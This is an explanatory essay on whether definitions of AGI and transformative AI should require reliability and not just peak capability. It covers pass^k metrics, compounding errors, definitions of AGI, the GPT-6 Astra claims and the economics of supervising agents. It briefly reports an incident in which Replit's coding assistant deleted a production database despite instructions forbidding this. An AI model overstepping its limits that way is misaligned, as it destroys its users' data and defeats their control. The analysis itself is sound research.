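# Should thresholds for transformative AI require reliability as well as peak capability?

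## What is the difference between peak capability and reliability?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Transformative AI means AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. People treat both as thresholds, forecasting when AI will cross them and increasingly arguing about whether it already has. Most definitions in use are based on what a system can do at its best or on average, and include little about how often it fails or how much damage its failures cause.

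Suppose an AI agent (a language model that takes actions with software tools as well as answering questions) can do most human work on a good attempt but occasionally fails badly. Has it crossed the threshold for transformative AI? One could argue that it has because it clearly has the ability, or that it hasn't because an agent that a person has to watch all day hasn't replaced much of that person's work. Bad failures already occur in practice. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists an incident in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database although its instructions forbade this.

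Driverless cars are the usual comparison because good demonstrations came years before cars drove with nobody at the wheel. By October 2010, Google's cars had driven 140,000 miles on California roads with trained people aboard to take over, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google is testing self-driving cars* (2010). Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that in about 2014 he had a perfect ride around Palo Alto with Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, and thought the technology was very close. Waymo opened its driverless service to the general public in Phoenix on October 8, 2020 (Waymo, 2020). The comparison may be too pessimistic. Patel suggested to Karpathy that much of that time went on basic perception and common sense, which current models already have. Karpathy only partly agreed, since the models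 still have many gaps.

### The vocabulary

When an agent does the same work many times, its results form a distribution. Peak capability is the good end of that distribution, the hardest thing the system can do on a good attempt. Most benchmarks report average performance. The tail is the rare outcomes at the bad end, which barely change the average. Reliability is how rarely, predictably and harmlessly a system fails over many attempts in real conditions.

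A system's failure rate is the number of failures per unit of exposure, where exposure is the amount of use over which someone counts failures, measured in tasks, hours or miles. The choice of unit matters. As Patel and Karpathy noted, a coding agent writes code without pause, so one serious mistake per seven years' worth of human work would occur far more often than once every seven calendar years.

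Engineers count success rates in nines. A rate of 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three, and each added nine cuts failures tenfold. Over 10,000 tasks, those rates mean 1,000, 100 and 10 failures. Karpathy called progress in self-driving a "march of nines" in which every nine takes the same amount of work, and guessed that his team got through two or three in five years. In *New Paper*, a plain-language account of the research on agent reliability, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan also expect each nine to be about as hard as the last. They think high-stakes autonomous work needs three to five nines. These are the expectations of experienced people, none of whom has measured how much work a nine takes.

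Severity is how much harm a failure does, as distinct from how often it happens. How much of either people can put up with depends on who is checking. Unsupervised deployment means use in which nobody checks an agent's actions before they take effect. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, Rabanser and colleagues write, "yet an unacceptable autonomous system". Supervision can also hide weaknesses. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) makes the point that human supervisors may unconsciously smooth over novel situations, which then come to light only when the car drives alone. (Waymo has an obvious interest in the value of driverless miles, but the mechanism is plausible.)

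Reliability engineering defines reliability more strictly than the definition above, as the probability that a system will work without failure for a given length of time under conditions stated beforehand. Applying this definition requires knowing what counts as a failure, what mix of situations the system will encounter (its operational profile), and the limits within which the reliability claim holds. Rabanser and colleagues argue that all three are still unclear for AI agents. An agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route, it can encounter any web page or instruction, and the software around it keeps changing.

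So they measure four more modest properties. Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task; a refund agent that approves the same request three times out of five is inconsistent. Robustness is whether performance holds up when a tool times out or a user words the request differently. Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence predicts its success. Safety, in their narrow sense, is whether the harm stays limited when the agent fails.

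Reliability needs a separate vocabulary from capability because two agents with the same accuracy can fail in quite different ways. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a capable enough agent would also be reliable, but only at 100% accuracy, where it never fails and so is trivially consistent.

### Three agents with the same average

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks. Agent A solves each task on a random 90% of its runs, while Agent B always solves the same 90 tasks and never solves the other 10. Both average 90%, so the average score alone doesn't distinguish them.

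Two other statistics can distinguish peak capability from reliability. Programming benchmarks have long used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits work where a test can pick out a successful attempt. For work where every attempt counts, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. They introduced it in *τ-bench*, which tests customer-service agents on simulated customers. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. When k = 1, both equal the average success rate.

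With five runs per task, agent A has a pass@5 of 1 − 0.1^5, or 99.999%, and a pass^5 of 0.9^5, or 59%. Agent B scores 90% on both because extra runs don't change its results.

Agent C has the same success rate as A on every task, but one in a hundred of its failures (one run in a thousand) permanently deletes files.

| Agent | Average | pass@5 | pass^5 | Worst failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 99.999% | 59% | A wasted run |
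| B | 90% | 90% | 90% | A wasted run |
| C | 90% | 99.999% | 59% | Permanent loss of files |

Whether A or B is better depends on the use. If there is an easy and trustworthy way to check results, and failed attempts do no harm, A is nearly perfect because it can retry until it passes. Without such a check, B is easier to work with, provided someone can find out which ten tasks it fails on and give those to a person. Rabanser and colleagues prefer this kind of agent for that reason, and their consistency score reflects it. They score each task as (2p − 1)^2, where p is the agent's success rate on that task. The score is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. B scores 1 and A scores 0.64.

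But B's advantage depends on the operational profile, the mix of tasks it is given. Suppose half of an office's requests are of the ten kinds B can't do. B's success rate there would be 50%, while A's would still be 90%. B's 90% on the benchmark depended on the benchmark's mix of tasks as well as on B's abilities.

C has the same numbers as A, including the consistency score, but no sensible manager would treat the two alike. If an ordinary failure wastes $10 of someone's time and a deletion costs $100,000, A's failures cost $1 per task on average and C's cost about $101. Nearly all of the difference comes from the one run in a thousand that ends in a deletion. Scores that multiply frequency by severity don't fully capture this difference. Rabanser and colleagues compute safety as one minus the product of a violation's probability and its average severity, on a scale where the worst harm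 counts as 1. If only its deletions count as violations, C would score 0.999. They recognize the problem, call safety violations a "tail phenomenon", and keep the safety score out of their overall average so that good scores on other measures can't hide it.

Testers estimate pass@k and pass^k from n runs of a task. The estimate of pass^k is the share of sets of k runs in which every run succeeded; for pass@k, it is the share with at least one success. An agent that succeeded on nine runs out of ten gets an estimated pass^5 of 50% on that task, because half of all sets of five include the failed run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds the condition that earlier attempts must leave the outside world unchanged for later ones. Testers can reset a database between runs, but an agent that has sent a real payment can't try again from the same starting point, so a high pass@k is often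 of little use outside the laboratory.

The choice of statistic greatly affects how far apart models' scores are. Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) ran 19 models five times each on the 467 tasks in *APIFlow-Bench*, which are made up of requests between programs. The models were within 7 percentage points of each other on pass@5, the share of tasks solved in at least one of five runs, but spanned 44 points on pass^5, the share solved in all five.

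### How errors compound

Small failure rates matter more in longer tasks. If a task has n independent steps and the agent cannot correct its errors, the whole task succeeds with probability p^n, where p is the probability that each step succeeds. When each step succeeds 90% of the time, a 10-step task succeeds 35% of the time. Raising the per-step rate to 99% raises that to about 90%, but a 100-step task would still succeed only 37% of the time.

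In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, the number of steps it can take before its chance of making no errors drops to s is about ln(s)/ln(p). For a 50% chance, that is about 7 steps at 90% accuracy per step, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. The gain from 99% to 99.9% is less than one percentage point and looks like stagnation on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible task ten times longer.

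Agents A and B show how much all this depends on failures being independent. If each agent has to repeat one randomly chosen task ten times, A finishes without errors 35% of the time. B does so 90% of the time, because it fails only if the task is one of the ten it gets wrong. If the job instead consists of ten different tasks drawn at random from the hundred, B loses its advantage and finishes without errors about 33% of the time.

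Real agents depart from the formula in both directions. Wan and colleagues chained up to 20 subtasks together. GPT-5.5 averaged 94.9% on single subtasks, so the formula predicts that it would complete about 35% of 20-subtask chains, but it completed 72.7%. The paper offers two explanations. One is that successes cluster, as they do with agent B, so a model that handles the early part of a chain tends to handle the rest. The other is that an agent could pass without getting every step right, because the grading checks only the end result and the earlier steps that later ones depend on. The median successful run on a chain of 20 used 14 tool calls, so many of these chains were shorter than their nominal length. The gap between the predicted and actual rates therefore overstates how reliably the models complete long chains.

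*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports a case where a model did worse than the formula predicts. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. For tasks about four times as long, the formula predicts 33.0%, but the model managed 22.2%. The paper attributes the shortfall to correlated errors, since an agent that has formed a wrong hypothesis tends to stick to it. But correlation alone can't explain it, because clustered failures make a clean run more likely, as with agent B. For the success rate to fall below the prediction, later steps must fail more often than early ones, or the long tasks must be harder step for step.

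Sinha and colleagues found that some models do get worse at later steps. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers and asked them to keep a running total as new words came in, so that the task needed no planning or outside knowledge. They then planted errors in the record of earlier turns. The more errors they planted, the more often a model got turn 100 wrong. Larger models were no less affected, but "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, were largely unaffected.

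*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law", and that seems right. It is a baseline to compare agents against, but a poor forecast for any particular agent.

The assumption that errors can't be repaired is the weaker of the two. People often make mistakes in long projects and still finish them, because they notice the mistakes and fix them. If an agent errs on 10% of steps but catches and fixes nine in ten of those errors, its effective reliability rises from 90% to 99% per step, and its chance of completing ten steps rises from 35% to about 90%. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) takes this to an extreme by splitting a very long task into the smallest possible pieces and correcting errors along the way.

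Some mistakes can't be repaired, which is the problem agent C runs into. An agent can rewrite a wrong formula in a spreadsheet, but it can't recall a payment or restore files that have no backup, however quickly it notices the mistake. Good recovery therefore removes many ordinary failures but leaves the irreversible ones, which also show up least in an average.

### What to require, and how to check it

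Disputes about thresholds often run together two questions: what a definition should require, and what evidence would show that a system meets the requirement.

A proposal might deny the label "AGI" to any system that destroys data on more than one task in a million. Whether that limit is sensible depends on how often people do the same, how much damage results, and what the term is for, so running more tests won't settle it. Tests can show whether a particular agent stays within the limit, but this is hard to establish. Agent C destroys data on one task in a thousand, which is a thousand times the limit, yet a trial of 100 tasks with five runs each would have about a 61% chance of recording no deletions.

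A requirement that is easy to test can also be a poor one. Requiring five successes out of five would be simple to check on a benchmark, but it would not measure how severe failures are, and agent C would meet it on most tasks.

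## What do current definitions of general and transformative AI say about reliability?

Definitions of AGI usually imply that a system must be somewhat reliable, but they rarely specify how reliable. Definitions of transformative AI don't mention reliability. The argument that they don't need to, because an unreliable system wouldn't transform anything, is weaker than it seems.

### Definitions based on work and ability

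OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Highly autonomous" implies some reliability, because a system that needs constant supervision isn't very autonomous. "Outperform" is less clear, because it could refer to success rate or to the cost of mistakes. Agent C from the previous section, which occasionally deletes files, has a higher success rate than an office worker who succeeds on 80% of tasks. But at the same prices as before, the agent's mistakes cost about $101 per task, compared with $2 for the worker's.

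People interpret the charter's definition very differently. The policy analyst Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, basically met it. A January 2026 post in Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter that Ajeya Cotra edits, disagreed, arguing that Opus 4.5 still couldn't do some useful things that people do, such as managing a profitable vending machine.

In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) group the charter with the computer scientist Nils Nilsson's 2005 "employment test", which measures progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can do "acceptably". This test comes closer to requiring reliability because it counts whole jobs, and no employer would accept a bookkeeper who does excellent work on most days but occasionally loses the ledger. However, someone still has to decide what is acceptable. Blili-Hamelin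 and colleagues argue that every definition of AGI contains such value judgments, often unacknowledged.

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) defines "Competent AGI" as a system that performs at least as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. "Expert" requires the 90th percentile and "Virtuoso" the 99th, while superintelligence must outperform everyone. These thresholds could include reliability, since a skilled adult's performance includes that adult's mistakes, but this depends on how testers score performance, and the paper leaves the design of a benchmark to others.

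Morris and colleagues count errors against a system. They rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert but not Virtuoso partly because it drew hands with the wrong number of fingers. They also rejected Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig's argument that the language models of 2023 were already AGI, replying that a model isn't yet good enough if it can do mathematics but "is not reliably correct". Agüera y Arcas still holds his view, which is about the only prominent one that doesn't consider reliability. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), that "We got AGI when we started to have language". As Musser explains the idea, pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

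Two of the framework's other choices reduce the role of reliability. The first is the principle of "potential, not deployment", under which a system only has to be shown to be able to do the tasks. There are good reasons for this, since laws or social resistance may keep a capable system out of use, but a demonstration only shows what the system can do when someone is watching. The second is to count a system that passes most of a benchmark as general for practical purposes, because any failures that testers haven't found will eventually be "so specialized or atypical as to be practically irrelevant". That seems reasonable for breadth but is wrong for severity, because an atypical failure can also do the most damage, as it does for agent C.

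Morris and colleagues rate autonomy separately from capability, on a six-level scale from no AI to "AI as an Agent". At the top level, an AI works without continuous oversight but consults people when necessary, which they expect would probably require Virtuoso AGI or better. A system could therefore be a Competent AGI for years without anyone trusting it to work alone. They also suspect that driverless cars may need to outperform every human driver before the public accepts them, even though a fully autonomous car might fairly be rated at the 99th percentile. The autonomy scale adds information, but it doesn't affect whether a system counts as AGI.

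*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and measures this with tests of human intelligence. It splits cognition into ten domains, such as reasoning, memory and vision, each worth 10% of the total score. An AI that scores 100% counts as AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

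One item in this scheme explicitly limits errors. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, a model without search tools must keep made-up answers below 5%. The item is worth 4 points out of 100, and GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on it. A 5% error rate is only a little better than one nine of reliability (90%), and the test covers recalling facts rather than taking actions. Other requirements are looser. For example, everyday moral judgments need only 80% accuracy on a standard dataset. The scheme doesn't account for how much harm an error does.

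Hendrycks and colleagues write that their score isn't a direct predictor of automation and warn that a high total can hide a critical weakness. Their example is a system with no long-term memory, which is a missing ability rather than a rare failure. They also define a separate milestone, "Replacement AI", which does almost all tasks "more effectively and affordably" than people and makes human labor economically obsolete. This definition implicitly requires reliability, since an AI whose mistakes cost more than it saves in wages isn't affordable.

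The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is one of the few people to use the word "reliability" in a definition of AGI. In 2022, he described AGI as intelligence that is flexible and general, "with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence" (quoted in Morris et al.). The comparison with humans gives a rough standard, but it doesn't specify which people to compare with, or whether to count mistakes or the damage they cause.

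Marcus later made the idea more concrete in a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (2024) lists ten tasks, and both men agree that success at eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. Several tasks include a condition about errors. An AI must "reliably" answer questions about new novels, write legal briefs "without hallucinating any cases", and "reliably construct bug-free code" of more than 10,000 lines. Others, such as writing a Pulitzer-caliber book, test peak capability.

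However, the bet rarely specifies how many times the AI has to succeed. The exception is converting mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check, where the AI must succeed on 20 papers out of 20. Even this is a modest standard, as an AI that fails on one paper in twenty would get all 20 right about 36% of the time. The judges are also supposed to decide whether each task is "technically feasible" at a modest cost, and the suggested $1 million of computing plus ten person-weeks of effort would pay for many failed attempts. And since eight tasks are enough, an AI could win the bet for Brundage without writing reliable code or accurate legal briefs.

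### Definitions based on effects

Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI in 2016 by its consequences, as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition has no requirement about how the AI works or how often it fails. One of his more detailed criteria is AI that could do most of the world's full-time jobs unaided, at about the cost of employing people. "Unaided" implies some reliability, much as OpenAI's "highly autonomous" does.

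Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone distinguish three levels of transformative AI in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), because people were using one term for very different amounts of change. The first level is AI that could irreversibly change a single area, such as warfare. The second is AI that could change most important aspects of life, and the third, "radically transformative" AI, could bring change on the scale of the industrial revolution. The definitions refer to the potential for such change, so a technology can qualify before the change has happened. None of the three definitions includes reliability.

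A definition could also use profit as its threshold. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly treated AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. Accountants could check whether a system met this threshold, which isn't true of most definitions. But as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, the iPhone has made billions without being generally intelligent. A chatbot could presumably also make billions without being reliable enough to work alone.

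A January 2026 post in Planned Obsolescence proposes replacing "AGI" with a more vivid milestone, a completely self-sufficient AI population. The AIs, together with their chips, robots and power stations, would qualify if they "could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" even if every human suddenly died. They would have to maintain and eventually replace everything they run on, which implies a lot of reliability. But the requirement applies to the population as a whole, so individual agents could fail often as long as others noticed and repaired the damage. A fault shared by all the copies would be a much bigger problem.

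This milestone depends on deployment, since AIs capable of running a power grid wouldn't survive on their own if people had never given them access to one. The post calls this "a feature rather than a bug", on the assumption that companies will race to automate their own supply chains as soon as they can. Morris and colleagues take the opposite position with their principle of potential over deployment. Nobody can run the decisive test of self-sufficiency, which would require removing all humans, and the post expects a period in which people aren't sure whether a self-sufficient AI population exists.

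### Forecasting questions

Forecasting questions about AGI need criteria that a judge can apply. The best-known one, on the forecasting site Metaculus, is about when someone will devise, test and announce the first general AI system. Manifold's copy, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, includes the same criteria. The system must be "Able to reliably pass a 2-hour, adversarial Turing test", in which judges ask difficult questions and try to unmask the computer. But according to the copy in Longterm Wiki, "A single demonstration" is sufficient. A system that passes half the time would therefore qualify after two attempts on average, so the word "reliably" adds nothing to this criterion. In a snapshot from February 2026, about 1,800 forecasters put the date at April 2033.

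*A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* is more specific about reliability. One of its criteria is that Tesla's self-driving software makes "fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles", which gives a failure rate, a unit of exposure and at least a rough idea of severity. This criterion is also about cars, where people were already used to counting accidents per mile.

| Definition or test | Operative words or requirement | Does it require reliability? |
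|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | "highly autonomous", "outperform humans" | By implication |
| Nilsson's employment test | Machines do human jobs "acceptably" | By implication |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Generality, which came with language | No |
| Morris and colleagues | Percentiles of skilled adults | By implication, with autonomy on a separate scale |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Proficiency of "a well-educated adult" | Explicitly in one item: under 5% made-up answers |
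| Marcus (2022) | "reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence" | Explicitly, without a number |
| Marcus and Brundage | "reliably", "bug-free" | Explicitly, but a trial count for only one task |
| Karnofsky | A transition like the industrial revolution | Only through the effect |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone | The potential for irreversible change | No |
| Self-sufficient AI population | AIs survive and multiply without people | By implication, for the population as a whole |
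| Metaculus question | "reliably pass" a Turing test | In name, but one demonstration is enough |
| Bet on short timelines | Under one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Explicitly, for driving |

### Does a large effect prove reliability?

Defenders of effect-based definitions could argue that these definitions don't need a reliability clause. Businesses don't hand important work to systems that keep breaking things, so if AI has transformed the economy, it must have been reliable enough to do so.

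The argument is sound, but "reliable enough" is a weak conclusion because it includes whatever supervision people provided. Suppose AI transforms the economy while people check every important action before it takes effect. Karnofsky's definition would be satisfied, yet no one would have learned whether the agents could work unchecked. (Some large effects may need little reliability in the first place, which is the subject of the next section.)

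An effect can also come before the worst failures. Imagine that most banks switch to the same lending agent, which works well for ten years and then makes terrible loans everywhere in the first deep recession it encounters. The agent would have transformed banking before the recession, but its record up to then would show only that it was reliable in good times, because its operational profile hadn't yet included a deep recession. By the effect-based argument, the transformation would already have been enough to show that the agent was reliable.

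Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's version doesn't support the argument, because it requires only the potential for change. A system that often fails today might have enormous potential if someone could fix the failures. A definition that requires an actual transition includes some reliability, but people can confirm that a system meets it only after the transition. If the definition requires only potential, people can apply it in advance, but they need another way to judge whether the system is reliable enough to realize that potential.

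Having to wait for confirmation is a serious problem for some purposes. Nobody in 1780 could have confirmed that an industrial revolution was under way. This is only an inconvenience for a forecaster, since bets resolve after the event anyway. But regulators, and hospitals deciding whether to let an agent prescribe drugs, can't wait to find out whether the agent transformed medicine.

The absence of an effect is hard to interpret too. Morris and colleagues note that a system could be capable of valuable work and still not do it, for legal, ethical or social reasons. If AI agents still aren't doing most accounting in five years, this might be because they make too many mistakes or because the law requires a human signature, and an effect-based threshold doesn't distinguish between the two.

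### September 2026 as a test case

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, called the release the beginning of "the AGI era" and said "For me personally, I do think we're there." Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) pointed out that Nvidia had sold OpenAI the chips. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and said he expected voluntary slowdowns.

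*Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), from the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, found that neither Huang nor Greg Brockman had specified a definition, test or threshold in his statement about AGI. Marcus also complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman called AGI "this blurry thing" and recalled that OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognize. The Next Web, however, reported that he was using OpenAI's own definition, which it gave as systems generally smarter than humans. That differs from the wording in OpenAI's charter, but neither version specifies a failure rate.

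The AGI Society therefore compared Astra with a long list of tests that researchers have proposed over the years. Hardly any of them measure rare failure:

- The Turing test and Steve Wozniak's coffee test (enter an ordinary home and make coffee) are demonstrations. A system could pass on a good day.
- ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments, tests exploration, modeling, goal-setting and planning, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes it. These are all abilities. GAIA, a benchmark of everyday assistant tasks, likewise produces an average score.
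- Measures of how long a task an agent can finish do state a success rate. The usual rate is 50%, which is a long way from rare failure.
- Nilsson's employment test and the Marcus–Brundage tasks include reliability, but in words rather than rates.
- Waymo's comparison of its crash rate with that of human drivers does count rare failures over a known exposure. It is the only test on the list that plainly does so, and it measures a purpose-built driving system, not a general model like Astra.

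Astra's published results are also averages. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (a mathematics benchmark), 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (which tests computer use), and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Benchmark designers pick difficult tasks on purpose, so these scores don't show how often Astra would fail at ordinary office work. Nor does the 97.6% show that Astra can work unsupervised, since a failed attempt counts the same whether it does no harm or destroys a database.

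A model's ARC-AGI-3 score can also depend heavily on the software around it. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard setup and 99.9% with one that preserves OpenAI's reasoning state between requests. Anyone certifying Astra as reliable would have to specify which version of the whole system they meant. ARC Prize said it wasn't claiming AGI.

Mathematics provided other evidence of capability that September. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. It said that an internal model had generated the proof and that Astra had then formalized and verified it. The AGI Society fairly pointed out that work by a different system couldn't count as Astra's achievement. Mathematics is also the purest case of peak capability, because failed attempts use up only computing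 time and one success that survives checking is enough.

Some of the sceptics were describing a different kind of failure, in which a model can't do a task at all. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was very confident that there are trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He may well be right. But people can learn to work around a fixed list of things a model can't do, like the ten tasks that agent B always fails, whereas they can't work around failures that occur at random in work the model usually does well.

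### Jagged AGI

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, defined AGI in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) as "an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people do with a computer. He tested Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's new model, on a variety of hard tasks and concluded that it was "almost" AGI. He calls this "Jagged AGI" because the model matches or exceeds experts on much of the work but falls well short in places. He thinks the jaggedness is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations.

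One of Mollick's experiments comes close to testing unsupervised work. He told Fable to launch a business that would make at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers which parks and water projects are coming up for bids. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed to get this from a team of his MBA students.

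Then he stopped the experiment, because he worried that the business would take customers' money without giving them something of quality. He suspected that a few hours of human work a week would fix this. He wrote that if AGI means an AI "consistently running a business independently", "we are likely not there ...". So the model is almost AGI by his own definition, which is about expertise, but probably not by one that requires consistency. Stopping was sensible, but it meant that the experiment produced no evidence about how often such a business would fail.

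Another of his projects suggests why a person might still need to check the work. Fable rebuilt a demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and Mollick found no major errors in the result. But the first version was joyless and the second was childish, which an error count would miss. Fable fixed each problem within minutes once it was pointed out, but didn't identify any of them on its own. Mollick wasn't sure whether to blame the model, his instructions or a difference in taste.

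*Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists reliability among eight limitations that developers would have to overcome to reach AGI. It uses "AGI" as shorthand for AI capable of automating most cognitive labor, and draws on expert interviews, a literature review and a workshop. AISI says that errors make people less willing to use AI where the stakes are high, and that small errors compound over long tasks. It adds that models are often confidently wrong, which makes their mistakes harder to catch.

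Some of these limitations may not last. AISI also included a lack of original scientific insight, but a correct AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem would be enough to show that AI can have such insights. Unreliability could be just as temporary, but this would be harder to show because it takes many trials to establish that an agent rarely fails. AISI suggests tracking reliability with benchmarks for hallucination and for long chains of reasoning. These measure how often a model goes wrong, but not how much damage it does when it acts on a mistake.

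## Must a system be reliable to be transformative?

Whether AI has to be reliable to transform society depends mainly on what happens when it fails. An AI that usually fails could still have enormous effects if people can easily spot and discard its failures. But if failures take effect before anyone notices them, even an AI that rarely fails may do more harm than good.

### Is reliability part of skill?

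Commenters took both sides of this question under *Why I take short timelines seriously*, a post by NicholasKees (2024) on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. One commenter described two main ways AGI might fail to arrive within ten years. Regulators could treat AI like nuclear reactors, or AI could go "the way of self driving cars" and get stuck at 99% reliability when productive work needs 99.9999%. Closing that gap would mean cutting the failure rate by a factor of 10,000.

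One argument that unreliability would prevent AGI is that skill includes reliability. Nobody would call a car a skilled driver if it drove superbly 99% of the time and crashed fatally the other 1%. Similarly, an AI software engineer that was usually great but sometimes failed in bizarre ways that no human would would be stressful to supervise. On this view, people wouldn't put AIs in charge of much, and AIs wouldn't be transformative, until they were reliable enough.

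Vance made a similar point in *Humans are very reliable agents*, when driverless cars seemed "stuck in perpetual beta mode" while language and image models improved rapidly. Vance's main explanation for the gap was that benchmarks measure average performance, whereas driving and many other uses require more than a good average.

Another comment on NicholasKees's post suggested why skill and reliability are hard to separate. People drive so far between fatal accidents that they meet almost every kind of problem, including some that may need something close to general intelligence. The comment put the distance at roughly a million miles, but in the United States it is closer to 80 million miles per death, which strengthens the argument. If that is right, a driverless car lacks the last few nines of reliability because it lacks an ability, and it would gain them by becoming more intelligent.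 This seems plausible for failures in strange situations, but it explains less well why an agent sometimes fails a task it has already done correctly.

Driving is also a convenient example for people who think reliability is essential, because a driver's mistake can kill a bystander within seconds. One commenter replied by listing work that could be arranged so that robots do it with no humans nearby, such as cleaning a shop after it closes, moving goods in a fenced-off part of a warehouse, or mining. A robot would sometimes break a toilet or knock over a pile of goods, but it would be worth using if it cost less than human workers, including the cost of the damage. As its error rate fell, its owners could use it in more places. The commenter thought improved versions of existing systems could automate between 25% and 50% of the world economy this way.

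The commenter did not calculate that range, and it seems high. One of their examples of a tolerable failure, a robotic miner triggering a tunnel collapse, could put the mine out of business. But the mechanism is sound, because a fence makes failures less severe without any change to the software. The disagreement is also partly about what "reliable" means. If it includes how harmless the failures are, a robot behind a fence is more reliable than the same robot in a crowd. The commenters mostly used the word for how often a system fails, and in that sense the closed warehouse is a good counterexample. Search engines are another. A reply to *AI demands unprecedented reliability* describes them as extremely unreliable but still useful, and a bad search result wastes a second or two of the user's time.

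A more unusual objection was that an AI might "employ itself", in which case it wouldn't matter whether human managers would find it stressful to supervise. The response was to imagine a robot that assembles gears for other robots, but wrecks itself and the surrounding equipment on 1% of its assemblies. If each wreck costs as much as 200 assemblies, the robot would destroy the value of two assemblies for every one it made, so it would be useless even in an economy without humans.

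An AI working for itself still has to produce more than it destroys. This minimum could be much lower than an employer's standard, since an employer also has to worry about lawsuits, reputation and whether a person would do the job better. It would be lower still for an AI that acted against people's wishes and didn't have to compensate others for the harm it did.

### What checking costs

The fence example suggests that the required reliability depends on costs, and it is easy to work out how. Suppose an agent fails on a share p of its tasks and each failure costs L. Without supervision, failures cost pL per task on average. If someone checks every task at a cost of c and catches a share d of the failures, the average cost is c + p(1 − d)L instead. Checking is therefore worthwhile when

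p · d · L > c.

Suppose a failure costs $10,000, a check costs $20 and the checker catches 90% of failures. If the agent fails once in 100 tasks, the average cost per task is $100 without checking and $30 with it. If it fails once in 1,000 tasks, the average is $10 without checking and $21 with it. The costs are equal when the agent fails about once in 450 tasks, so working without checks is cheaper only if the agent succeeds more than 99.78% of the time.

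That number is very sensitive to the cost of a failure:

| Cost of one failure | Unsupervised work is cheaper below | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 2 failures in 9 | 78% |
| $1,000 | 1 in 45 | 97.8% |
| $10,000 | 1 in 450 | 99.78% |
| $1 million | 1 in 45,000 | 99.998% |

With the same $20 check, the three to five nines of reliability that Rabanser and colleagues want for high-stakes autonomous work would correspond to failures that cost between about $22,000 and $2.2 million. That standard seems about right for contracts and industrial equipment, and far too strict for sorting emails.

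The calculation also suggests that businesses will use agents long before they trust them to work alone. Suppose a person would do the task for $100 and make no expensive mistakes. If we ignore the price of computing, the checked agent costs $20 + $1,000p, which is cheaper than the person as long as p is below 8%. Businesses would therefore use an agent with a success rate between 92% and 99.78%, but have a person check its work.

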